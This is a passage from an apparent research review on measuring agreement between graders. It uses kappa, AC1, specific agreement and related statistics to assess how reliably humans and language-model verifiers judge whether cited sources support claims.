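specific agreement = 2 × citations that both gave the label ÷ (Ana's uses of the label + Ben's uses)

For "supported", this is 180 ÷ 188, or about 0.96. For "unsupported", it is 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.33. The next table compares these results with a second sample, in which Ana and Ben disagree just as often but both labels are common:

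| | Mostly supported | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "unsupported" | 2 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Specific agreement on "supported" | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Specific agreement on "unsupported" | 0.33 | 0.92 |

When the two graders use each label as often as each other, as they do here, kappa equals the sum of the two specific agreements minus 1. In the first column, that is 0.96 + 0.33 − 1 = 0.29. Kappa is low almost entirely because the graders agree so little on the rare label.

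### Real disagreement or a lopsided sample?

The two columns could describe equally skilled graders. Suppose that Ana and Ben each misjudge 4% of citations whose source supports the claim and 4% of those whose source doesn't, and that their errors are independent. They will agree on about 92% of all citations on average, whatever share is supported, but kappa will be about 0.85 if half are supported and about 0.30 if 98% are.

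In the second case, each grader wrongly rejects about four sound citations and correctly rejects about two bad ones, so about two-thirds of the "unsupported" verdicts are mistakes. The low kappa understates the graders' skill, but it is a good reason to doubt those verdicts. When fabricated references are rare, a program's flags are often wrong for the same reason.

A low kappa is more worrying when both labels are common. If Ana and Ben had each rejected half of the 100 citations but agreed on only 65, kappa would also be 0.30, but the low value could not be explained by one label being rare.

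AC1 has a different weakness, in that it can be high when graders agree about the many easy cases but hardly ever about the few errors. If Ben had accepted all 100 citations in the first sample without reading them, percentage agreement would have risen to 94% and AC1 from 0.91 to 0.94, while kappa would have fallen to zero. Specific agreement on "unsupported" shows the problem directly, provided the study also states how many citations got that label.

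### Published figures

Few studies of chatbot citations report how far people agreed about whether a source supported a claim, so evidence from related tasks is useful. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), three annotators compared claims from AI-written text with Google search results. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), five annotators compared claims from AI-written answers with news articles. In *SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students compared claims about simulated film viewers with transcripts of AI-written interviews. Graders in all three studies had to decide whether a text supported a claim, though none of the tasks involved references to the literature.

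Some of the studies in the table use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which extend the idea of kappa to three or more graders.

| Task | Study | Items graded | Graders | Same verdict | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and details, four scores | Seifi and Seyfi | 300 | 2 | 95% | Kappa 0.91 |
| Existence and details, five categories | Kang and colleagues | 157 | 2 | 81% | Kappa 0.70 |
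| Quality of the source, 1 to 5 | Sidhu and colleagues | Up to 1,249 | 3 | Not reported | ICC 0.945 |
| Support in search results | Song and colleagues | 50 | 3 | 82%, all three | Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| Support in news articles | Metropolitansky and Larson | 560 | 5 | Not reported | Alpha 0.49 |
| Support in cases cited by court opinions | Verma | 10 | 3 | 90%, all three | Fleiss' kappa 0.86, AC1 0.88 |
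| Support in cases cited by legal briefs | Verma | 10 | 3 | 80%, all three | Fleiss' kappa −0.07, AC1 0.85 |
| At least partial support in interviews | Shahabi and colleagues | 105 | 3 | 86%, all three | Kappa 0.11 to 0.37 by pair, AC1 0.89 |

### Existence, details and quality

In Seifi and Seyfi's study, two specialists scored 300 references from 0 to 3 without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. They gave the same score to 286 of them. In Kang and colleagues' study, two reviewers sorted 157 items into five categories (verifiable, partially verifiable, fabricated, a general mention of a guideline, and no reference) and agreed on 127.

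These two kappas can fairly be compared because, judging by the final labels, chance alone would produce similar agreement in both studies, about 32% in the first and 36% in the second. The gap between 0.91 and 0.70 therefore reflects a real difference in how often the graders agreed. The categories may partly explain the gap. For example, a guideline cited by title but without a year could be labeled either "partially verifiable" or a general mention. The final results also list 176 references, 19 more than the agreement figure covers.

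Sidhu and colleagues rated the quality of sources on a scale, so they used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). Put simply, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the sources:

ICC = variation between sources ÷ (variation between sources + variation between graders and random error)

An ICC of 0.945 means that differences between sources account for about 94.5% of the variation in ratings. An ICC can describe the reliability of a single grader or of the average of several, and the average is more reliable because individual graders' errors partly cancel out. Sidhu and colleagues do not state which they calculated. If 0.945 describes the average of their three ratings, the figure for one clinician would be about 0.85, which is still high.

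The range of sources, from journal articles to blogs, probably raised the clinicians' ICC. The ICC rises with the variety of the items, much as kappa rises when both labels are common, so the same clinicians might get a lower ICC if they rated only journal articles. They also wrote the paper together and discussed the scoring rules beforehand, so their agreement doesn't show how consistently other people would apply those rules.

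### Ten citations from legal briefs

The same three legal analysts produced both the highest and the lowest kappa for support, 0.86 on citations from court opinions and −0.07 on citations from briefs. Verma had them check that citations altered for a test of language models had lost their support. Of the ten citations from each source that all three analysts graded, they agreed on nine from opinions and eight from briefs, a difference too small to explain the fall in kappa.

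The fall comes mostly from the mix of verdicts. For the court opinions, the statistics imply 19 verdicts of one kind and 11 of the other. For the briefs, they fit only one pattern: 28 of the 30 verdicts were the same, and the two dissenting verdicts were about different citations. The common verdict was presumably "not on point", because Verma had altered at least seven of the ten. (The paper describes those seven as a type of alteration that it elsewhere says was impossible for briefs, so the exact mix is unclear.)

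No two analysts gave the rarer verdict to the same citation, so specific agreement on it was zero. Verma takes the AC1 of 0.85 as a sign of "genuine agreement", but three analysts who rejected every citation unread would have scored a perfect 1. The ten citations from briefs therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the analysts could recognise a sound one.

Ten citations are also too few for a stable result. If both dissenting verdicts had fallen on the same citation, Fleiss' kappa would have been 0.46 instead of −0.07. The analysts also labelled citations that the others did not see, for a total of 23 each from briefs. Two of them matched the labels Verma expected about 91% of the time and the third only 70%, a difference that barely shows in the shared citations.

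### What a high AC1 can hide

Shahabi and colleagues' larger sample gives a clearer picture of agreement. Their graders chose from four labels, which the researchers merged into positive ("supported" or "partially supported") and negative ("unsupported" or "contradicted"). The researchers attribute the low kappas to the high share of positive verdicts and point out that AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to that share, was 0.89.

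The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how often the graders, called A, B and C, gave negative verdicts to the same claims:

| Pair | Negative verdicts by each | In common | Specific agreement on negative verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 and 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 7 and 12 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| B and C | 2 and 12 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

All three graders accepted 90 of the 105 claims. Nine claims got one negative verdict, six got two, and none got three. The sample was lopsided, as the researchers say, but the graders also disagreed about which claims lacked support. The AC1 of 0.89 mainly reflects the 90 claims they all accepted.

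Another part of the same project had more disagreement but a higher kappa. Three of the researchers decided whether to remove each of 105 simulated interview answers, keep it with a warning or leave it alone. All three agreed on only 67%, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.66. An automated auditor had already sorted the answers into the same three groups, and the researchers had sampled 35 from each, so all three verdicts were common. Within each group, where the verdicts were more alike, kappa was only 0.27 to 0.34.

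### Why graders disagree

Much of the disagreement in Shahabi and colleagues' study was about the border between full and partial support. With all four labels, pairs of graders gave the same one to only 46–70% of the claims, although 97–98% of their verdicts were the same or one step apart. The rubric defined the labels as follows:

| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Supported | Specific content in the interview directly justifies the claim |
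| Partially supported | The interview has relevant content, but the claim is stronger or more specific |
| Unsupported | The interview has no relevant evidence, although the claim fits the viewer's profile |
| Contradicted | The interview has evidence against the claim |

These definitions do not specify how explicit the evidence must be. Grader C seems to have required the interview to contain nearly the same words as the claim, while A and B accepted a paraphrase. As a result, A called 69% of the claims fully supported, B 42% and C 25%, though all three judged the same claims and transcripts. A study that had hired only one of them could have reported any of these rates.

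Graders can also miss a passage. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, annotators had to search nine or ten news articles, roughly 6,000 words in total, for evidence about each claim. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found that some were mistakes and others came from reasonable differences in how people understood the claim or the evidence. The annotators' instructions give the example "India is larger than China", which may be true for population but false for area.

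Ambiguity may affect agreement more than the length of the source does. Metropolitansky and Larson asked annotators to mark any verdict they were unsure of. Alpha was 0.68 for claims where no annotator was unsure and 0.38 for the rest. Agreement was no better in *AmbiFC*, an earlier dataset they use for comparison, even though its annotators read passages of at most 20 sentences and so had far less to search. Alpha there was 0.55 for the more certain cases and 0.21 for the less certain ones. The two studies used different claims and annotators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

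Song and colleagues examined the nine claims, out of 50, about which their annotators did not all agree. They give four causes:

- An annotator made a simple mistake, such as misreading a name.
- The wording allowed more than one reading, for example when the claim said "can" and the source "could".
- The claim was too long and complex to check easily.
- The source supported the claim only indirectly, and somebody missed a step in the reasoning.

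Only the first is clearly due to carelessness. Clearer wording or shorter claims could reduce some of the others, but graders would still have to decide how much inference to allow.

Experts have these problems too. Verma's analysts all had experience of litigation and had helped to define the types of citation in the study, but one of them still departed from the expected labels much more often than the others. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to grade answers to patients' questions and gave them a detailed guide with examples. The physicians agreed fairly well about whether an answer was correct, but poorly about whether it adequately mentioned risks. To judge that, a physician has to decide what the answer should have included, which cannot be determined from the answer alone.

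Specialists should be better at noticing when a source measured something slightly different from what the claim describes. They may also fill gaps from their own knowledge and accept a citation that a stricter reader would reject. None of these studies had experts and lay readers grade the same citations, so they can't show which effect is larger.

### What raises agreement

Bologna and colleagues tested one remedy directly by having the physicians grade some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders choosing at random would use every label equally often. The table gives both versions of the sentence-level result, one based on three-point ratings of single sentences and one that combines the sentences into a yes-or-no verdict on the answer:

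| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Grading answers sentence by sentence improved agreement about correctness but greatly reduced it for relevance, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Judging whether a source supports a claim is more like judging correctness, since a grader can compare one claim with one passage. Grading by sentence may therefore help with citations too, although Bologna and colleagues did not grade any.

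Part of the improvement may come from the measure. Randolph's kappa does not adjust for one verdict being much more common than others. If nearly every sentence was correct, the physicians would have had a high agreement score just by accepting most of them.

Grading by sentence also took longer, averaging 460 seconds per answer compared with 239 for grading the answer as a whole, even though the physicians judged at most six sentences from each. Ratings based on three sentences correlated strongly with those based on six and took about half the work. Three sentences may be enough to estimate an average quality score, but grading so few would miss many individual errors.

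Using fewer labels is a common way to reduce disagreement, but its effect is mixed. When Shahabi and colleagues merged four labels into two, agreement within pairs of graders rose from 46–70% to 89–93%. Kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.37 for graders A and C, but fell from 0.30 to 0.20 for A and B and from 0.43 to 0.11 for B and C. The merger removed the distinction that had caused most of the disagreement. One of the two remaining labels was used far more often than the other, and the graders' different standards for rejecting a claim mattered more. The merger also hid the difference between claims with full support and claims that went beyond their source, which may be what a study of citations needs to measure.

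Training could bring graders' standards closer together. Seifi and Seyfi's specialists completed a calibration exercise before scoring any references. Metropolitansky and Larson gave candidates a test of 42 claims, hired four of the six people who finished it, and sent them detailed feedback after the test and again after the first batch of work. Shahabi and colleagues gave their graders no such training, which they list as a limitation. The comparison favours training, but these studies differ in many other ways, and none compared trained with untrained graders on the same task.

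Metropolitansky and Larson also required annotators to quote at least one passage when they called a claim supported or refuted, and the quotations for a supported claim had to cover every part of it. This may discourage people from accepting a source just because it is on the right topic. It also helps a reviewer diagnose disagreements. If two annotators quote different passages, one may have missed something, but if they quote the same passage, they probably disagree about what it means or how strictly to read the claim.

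The rubric can settle many of those differences in advance, for example by specifying whether a paraphrase is enough for full support and whether the grader may combine facts from two pages. A strict and a lenient rubric can be equally reasonable, and both could produce high agreement, but they would give different error rates.

### What a consensus conceals

Researchers usually settle disagreements between graders before calculating an error rate, by having the graders discuss each case, asking a third person to decide, or taking the majority label. Each citation then has a single final label, so readers can't tell which citations the graders disagreed about.

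How graders settle disagreements can bias the error rate. Kang and colleagues' reviewers disagreed about 30 of the 157 records and resolved them by searching again and applying strict rules. They classified any article they could not retrieve as fabricated, which could mislabel a real article missing from the databases. Song and colleagues labelled a claim "inconclusive" if the three annotators had no majority, and later merged that label with "contradicted" to form "unsupported", so the lack of a majority counted against the text. This affected only about two of the 50 claims.

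For 19% of the claims in Metropolitansky and Larson's study, the final label came from one of the two researchers. In most of these cases, the evidence was in articles that the other annotators had not seen. In the rest, there was no majority, or the researchers concluded that the annotators had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions. These are sensible reasons to correct a label, but they mean that a program tested against the final labels is scored partly on how well it matches one researcher's judgement. The alpha of 0.49 was calculated from the verdicts before these corrections.

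Shahabi and colleagues report that, by majority vote, 94% of the claims had at least partial support. That figure is fairly robust, since the three graders' own rates ranged from 89% to 98%. The majority rated 41% of the claims fully supported, but the individual graders' rates varied much more, at 25%, 42% and 69%. Publishing the range alongside the majority result would show readers how much the result depends on the choice of grader. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest that future studies also publish the spread of verdicts on each claim.

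Graders can agree completely and still be wrong. Two people who search the same databases will both fail to find a book that those databases don't list. Colleagues who grade for their own paper, as Zhang and colleagues' two annotators did, may also share assumptions that aren't in the written rubric.

### Studies with one grader

Some studies are designed in a way that makes it impossible to measure agreement between graders. In Bernstein and colleagues' test of ChatGPT-5, five medical students each asked the chatbot the same 70 questions and graded the references in the answers they received. ChatGPT gave each student different answers, so no two students graded the same set of references. One student's error rate could be higher because that student was stricter or because ChatGPT did worse that time.

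Comparing a reference with its PubMed record requires less judgement than deciding whether a source supports a claim. The students counted any discrepancy as an error, which further reduced the need for judgement. But someone can still overlook a wrong digit or enter a result in the wrong column, and nobody repeated the checks, a limitation Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. İlter's count of fabricated references in survey papers also depends on one person's decisions.

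A second grader would not have to regrade every reference. If they regraded a random tenth of Bernstein and colleagues' 2,736 references and agreed with the first grader on about 95% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster within answers. But at the study's fabrication rate, that sample would contain only about 20 fabricated references. To measure agreement about fabrication, the second grader would also need extra references that the first had marked as fabricated, mixed with others so that their labels were not obvious.

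Related studies also often omit agreement figures. Bologna and colleagues' review included 14 studies with expert annotators, mostly on medical question answering, and only four of them reported how much the experts agreed.

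## Can language models grade citations reliably?

Checking by hand whether sources support the claims that cite them is slow, so researchers often use a program. An automated grader, or verifier, receives a claim and the text of its source and returns a verdict, sometimes with a score. It can grade thousands of citations cheaply, but the error rates researchers measure in testing are useful only if they stay the same on new citations.

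### Two kinds of automated grader

An *entailment model* is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether one text follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Given a source and a claim, the model estimates the probability that the claim follows from the source. Gao and colleagues used such a model to measure citation recall and precision automatically.

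*TracSum* (2025), a benchmark of medical summaries that cite their source sentences, compared an entailment model's scores with human judgements. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean they ranked the summaries identically. In one case, a human grader accepted three statements but the model rejected one of them, even though the figure in question, "533 patients", was in the text.

The other kind of grader is a general model, such as GPT-4o, with a rubric in its instructions. The rubric defines the labels and may include Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. Researchers can make the grader stricter or more lenient by rewriting the rubric, but small changes in wording can also alter the results unintentionally.

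AttrScore-3B is a small model trained specifically to judge citations, but it also takes instructions. In a test, it accepted 94% of supported claims and caught 48% of unsupported ones with one prompt. With another prompt, it accepted 87% and caught 72%.

### Five verifiers, one set of answers

Those two results come from *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested how much the choice of verifier matters. Four open models answered research questions, either on their own or inside a literature-review system (OpenScholar or PaperQA2). Five verifiers then checked whether the cited passages supported the answers' sentences.

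The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, partly because the set-ups differed. Even for the same answers, the strictest verifier's rate was three to six times the most lenient one's.

Goo and colleagues had also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a collection with human labels:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
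|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit that prompts a language model | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

For a closer comparison, they took 300 citations from the literature-review systems and three of the verifiers. Specific agreement on "supported" was high, at 0.90 to 0.96 for each pair, but specific agreement on "unsupported" was only 0.27 to 0.30. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of flags:

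| Pair | Flags by each | In common | Specific agreement on flags | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last column shows what agreement would have been if the stricter verifier had flagged everything that the more lenient one did. Agreement between AttrScore and DeBERTa could not have exceeded 0.39, because one flagged four times as many citations as the other. Much of their disagreement therefore comes from a difference in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations, but mostly different ones. This suggests that these two verifiers also differ in which citations they classify as bad, though the result is imprecise because there were so few flags (the 95% confidence interval is 0.08 to 0.50).

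Graders newer than GPT-4o and DeBERTa also differ in strictness. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI systems understand office documents, had three models grade the same assertions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 64%.

### Do measured error rates carry over?

Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to false alarms, because DeBERTa accepted only 25% of the supported claims in SciFact. The arithmetic doesn't fit. Suppose that 5% of the citations in the answers were truly unsupported and that DeBERTa made errors at the same rates as on SciFact. It would wrongly flag 75% of the supported citations and correctly flag 97% of the others:

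0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.97 ≈ 0.76

DeBERTa would have flagged 76% of the citations, but it actually flagged 14–18%. A different assumption about the true rate does not help, since it would have flagged 75% even if every citation had been sound. The other two verifiers also flagged fewer citations than their SciFact results predict:

| Verifier | Predicted flags, if 5% are unsupported | Actual flags among the 300 citations |
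|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 7% |
| DeBERTa | 76% | 18% |

If DeBERTa flagged 18% of the citations and 5% were unsupported, it rejected at most 19% of the supported ones (0.18 ÷ 0.95, assuming every flag was wrong). On SciFact, it rejected 75% of the supported ones. So a verifier's error rate on one set of citations may not apply to another.

The two sets may differ in how closely the claims match the wording of their evidence. Supported claims in SciFact share few words with their evidence, while a model that is given a passage to write from may stay closer to its wording. Passage length may also matter. AttrScore and DeBERTa process a passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters and accept the claim if any window supports it, so a longer passage gives them more chances to accept.

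False alarms may still explain much of the rise, but the SciFact results cannot show that. Nobody labelled the citations in the answers by hand, so it is unclear how many of DeBERTa's extra flags were mistakes rather than bad citations that AttrScore missed. The true rate could be near either end of the range, or outside it.

The same problem affects a standard way of correcting a grader's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two properties of a grader. Its *sensitivity* is the share of supported claims it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Then

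share accepted = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and, solving for the true share,

true share = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In one example, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 60% of a chatbot's claims are supported, the grader accepts 66% of them. If 90% are supported, it accepts 84%. The raw results overstate the worse chatbot's share of supported claims and understate the better one's. The formula recovers the true share for both.

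For DeBERTa, which accepted 82.3% of the 300 citations, the formula gives

(0.823 + 0.972 − 1) ÷ (0.248 + 0.972 − 1) ≈ 3.61

This would mean that 361% of the citations were supported. The results for GPT-4o (226%) and AttrScore (114%) are also impossible. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of supported claims changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they clearly did not here.

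A grader's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by their sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology exam questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3's. In one comparison, applying the same correction for grader error to both models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. To compare chatbots fairly, researchers therefore need some human labels for each chatbot's answers.

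### A guard with a stated catch rate

Goo and colleagues also propose a way to use an imperfect verifier. Many verifiers produce a score from 0 to 1, and the verdict depends on the threshold the researcher sets. The scores from AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa separated supported from unsupported claims in SciFact about equally well (AUC 0.87 to 0.90). Goo and colleagues therefore chose AttrScore, which is cheap to run, and set its threshold to catch a stated share of unsupported citations.

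The method needs a set of citations that are known to be unsupported. The researcher scores all *n* of them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the *k*th, where

*k* = (*n* + 1) × target catch rate, rounded up

The guard then flags any new citation that scores no higher than this threshold. Suppose that nine unsupported citations have these scores:

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.44, 0.70

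For a target of 80%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.44. If a new unsupported citation is like the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps around their scores, including those below the lowest and above the highest. Eight of those gaps are below 0.44, so the guard has an 80% chance of catching the citation. For a target of 95%, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the guard would have to flag everything.

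The added 1 matters when there are few labels. With 25 labelled cases and a target of 90%, a simple percentile caught 85% of unsupported citations on average, while this method caught 92%. With about 200 cases, the difference almost disappeared.

Before flagging a citation, the guard searches for another retrieved passage that supports the claim and moves the citation there if the verifier accepts the passage. In a test with known answers, a simple word-matching search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. In the real answers, most flagged claims had no other retrieved passage that supported them.

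The catch rate holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues took their labelled cases from QASA, a set of questions about research papers in which people had marked the supporting passages. They paired claims with other passages from the same paper. These were easy to reject, with an average AttrScore score of 0.20. The unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passage is on the right topic but contradicts the claim, averaged 0.50. Thresholds from the easy cases caught far fewer of the hard ones:

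| Target | Threshold | Easy cases caught | Hard cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

The 37% is based on only 71 hard cases, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval is 48%. The researchers consider these cases close to the hardest a guard would encounter, so the guard's catch rate in real use should fall between the two columns.

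The method guarantees a catch rate but does not limit false alarms. Catching 90% of the hard cases required raising the threshold to 0.83, at which the guard would flag about 46% of all citations in the systems' answers. At the original threshold, it flagged 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2. If 5% of the citations were unsupported and the guard caught 90% of those, it would correctly flag 4.5% of all citations, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

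Goo and colleagues recommend setting a new threshold for each system by labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. Taken literally, this would not solve the problem, because every flagged citation scores at or below the old threshold, so a threshold based on flagged citations alone could never be higher. The labelled sample has to include citations that the verifier accepted. If 5% of citations are unsupported, a random sample would need about 4,000 citations to contain 200 unsupported ones, and labelling them would require a lot of the hand grading that the verifier was meant to replace.

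### Model and human verdicts at TREC

The largest direct comparisons of how humans and models judge citation support come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their search systems on shared tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the conference and provides trained assessors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared these assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 submissions. Both judged whether the first passage cited after a sentence supported that sentence.

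On 22 topics, with 6,742 citations, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The two gave the same label 56% of the time, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. The last column follows from the published percentages:

| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o | Specific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% | 0.70 |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% | 0.39 |
| No support | 35% | 18% | 0.52 |

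The assessors graded 35% of the citations "no support", about twice the share that GPT-4o did. GPT-4o often chose "partial support" where an assessor chose "no support".

On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the share of matching labels rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped the assessors correct some of their own oversights, but they may also have accepted it when unsure, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the labels were better.

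Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to judge 537 of the citations GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed on. For citations from the first 22 topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges.

The evidence for that is limited. The sample contained only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often the new judge would have agreed with either side across all cases. There was also only one new judge, who was apparently lenient, giving "full support" to 50% of the sample, while the original assessors gave "no support" to 47%. A judge as strict as the original assessors might have sided with them. The study does show that when a model disagrees with a human label, the model is not always wrong.

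Human assessors were plainly wrong in some cases. One found no support for the statement that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Other assessors seem to have relied on what they already knew about a topic. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, gave partial credit to a passage that was only on the same topic, or confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists.

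The next year's comparison used a newer open model, GPT-OSS 120B, and answers to longer questions. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave each citation 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and none for no support, then averaged each system's points. The systems ranked in a similar order whether the model or human assessors judged the citations, and the researchers call the model "a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation" in ranking systems.

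The scores themselves were less similar. The model gave almost every system a higher score than the assessors did, typically by about 0.13, but the difference varied. One system scored 0.78 from the assessors and 0.82 from the model, while another scored 0.49 and 0.80. The second system therefore moved ahead of a third, which scored 0.62 from the assessors and 0.73 from the model. A model grader can give a good overall ranking but still get an error rate, or the order of two particular systems, wrong.

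### Agreement with one person and with a consensus

Other studies find that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues found this for DeepSeek in a study of clinical quotes, and Bologna and colleagues found it for GPT-4o and physicians judging whether medical answers were correct and relevant. Grading sentence by sentence helped the physicians agree with each other about correctness, but it improved their agreement with GPT-4o less.

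*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested how well three newer models judged whether sources supported claims. Its two annotators gave the same verdict on 88% of 49 claims. The models agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of claims and with the other on 90–95%, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash had labeled about half of the claims unsupported, so a model couldn't score well just by accepting every claim.

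GPT-5.2's agreement with the human annotators also varied, at 82% of claims for the first annotator and 94% for the second. It flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, and the researchers attribute this to GPT-5.2 judging overstatement more strictly. The two annotators mostly graded different claims, so differences between the claims may explain some of the gap.

Many studies compare a model's agreement with the annotators' majority verdict to the annotators' agreement with each other. This is less fair, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than one person's verdict. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in search-based models, had GPT-4o-mini classify citations in five ways. Its kappa against the majority verdict of three annotators was 0.79 to 0.88, and the annotators' agreement with each other was similar,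 at least 0.81 (Krippendorff's alpha).

Suppose that three people and a model each give the right verdict 90% of the time, that there are only two verdicts, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Comparison | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 82% |
| Majority of three people with the truth | 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 | 97.2% |
| Model with the majority | 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 | 88% |

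The model is exactly as accurate as each person, but its 88% looks better than their 82%.

Real data show the same effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the same model outputs on the same texts first with individual human coders and then with the coders' majority verdict. Alpha was 0.08 higher on average with the majority verdict. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, while the model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time.

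*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a fairer method. Researchers leave out one annotator at a time and compare both that person and the model with the remaining annotators, so the model is held to the same standard as the person it might replace. *STATe-of-Thoughts* made a similar comparison and found that the model did at least as well as the excluded person in 84% of cases. The majority vote alone did not explain the model's advantage.

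Even with a fair method, a model's measured agreement with humans depends on which humans are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average rating was reliable, so their ratings were not just noise, but the experts predicted that average no better than the model did. A claim that a model "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless the study describes those humans.

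Researchers can also take a majority vote among models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that this raised agreement with individual people by 0.07. But a vote cannot remove mistakes that the models share. When Thakur and colleagues gave the 537 disputed citations to another model, Llama 3.1 405B, its judgments agreed much more with GPT-4o's than with the original assessors'. For the first 22 topics, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors.

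### The same grader, asked again

A model may also grade the same item differently on repeated runs, because its choice of words is usually partly random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open models the same grading tasks three times, with identical prompts and settings. In the task closest to checking a citation, the models graded whether a summary was consistent with a news article.

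| Model | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so random guessing gives 50%. Running the models without randomness made their verdicts repeatable, whether right or wrong, but slightly less accurate than a typical single run with randomness. Taking the majority verdict from three runs improved accuracy a little but cost three times as much.

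Self-agreement was worse when the models had to choose the better of two conversations. Even Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the pairs.

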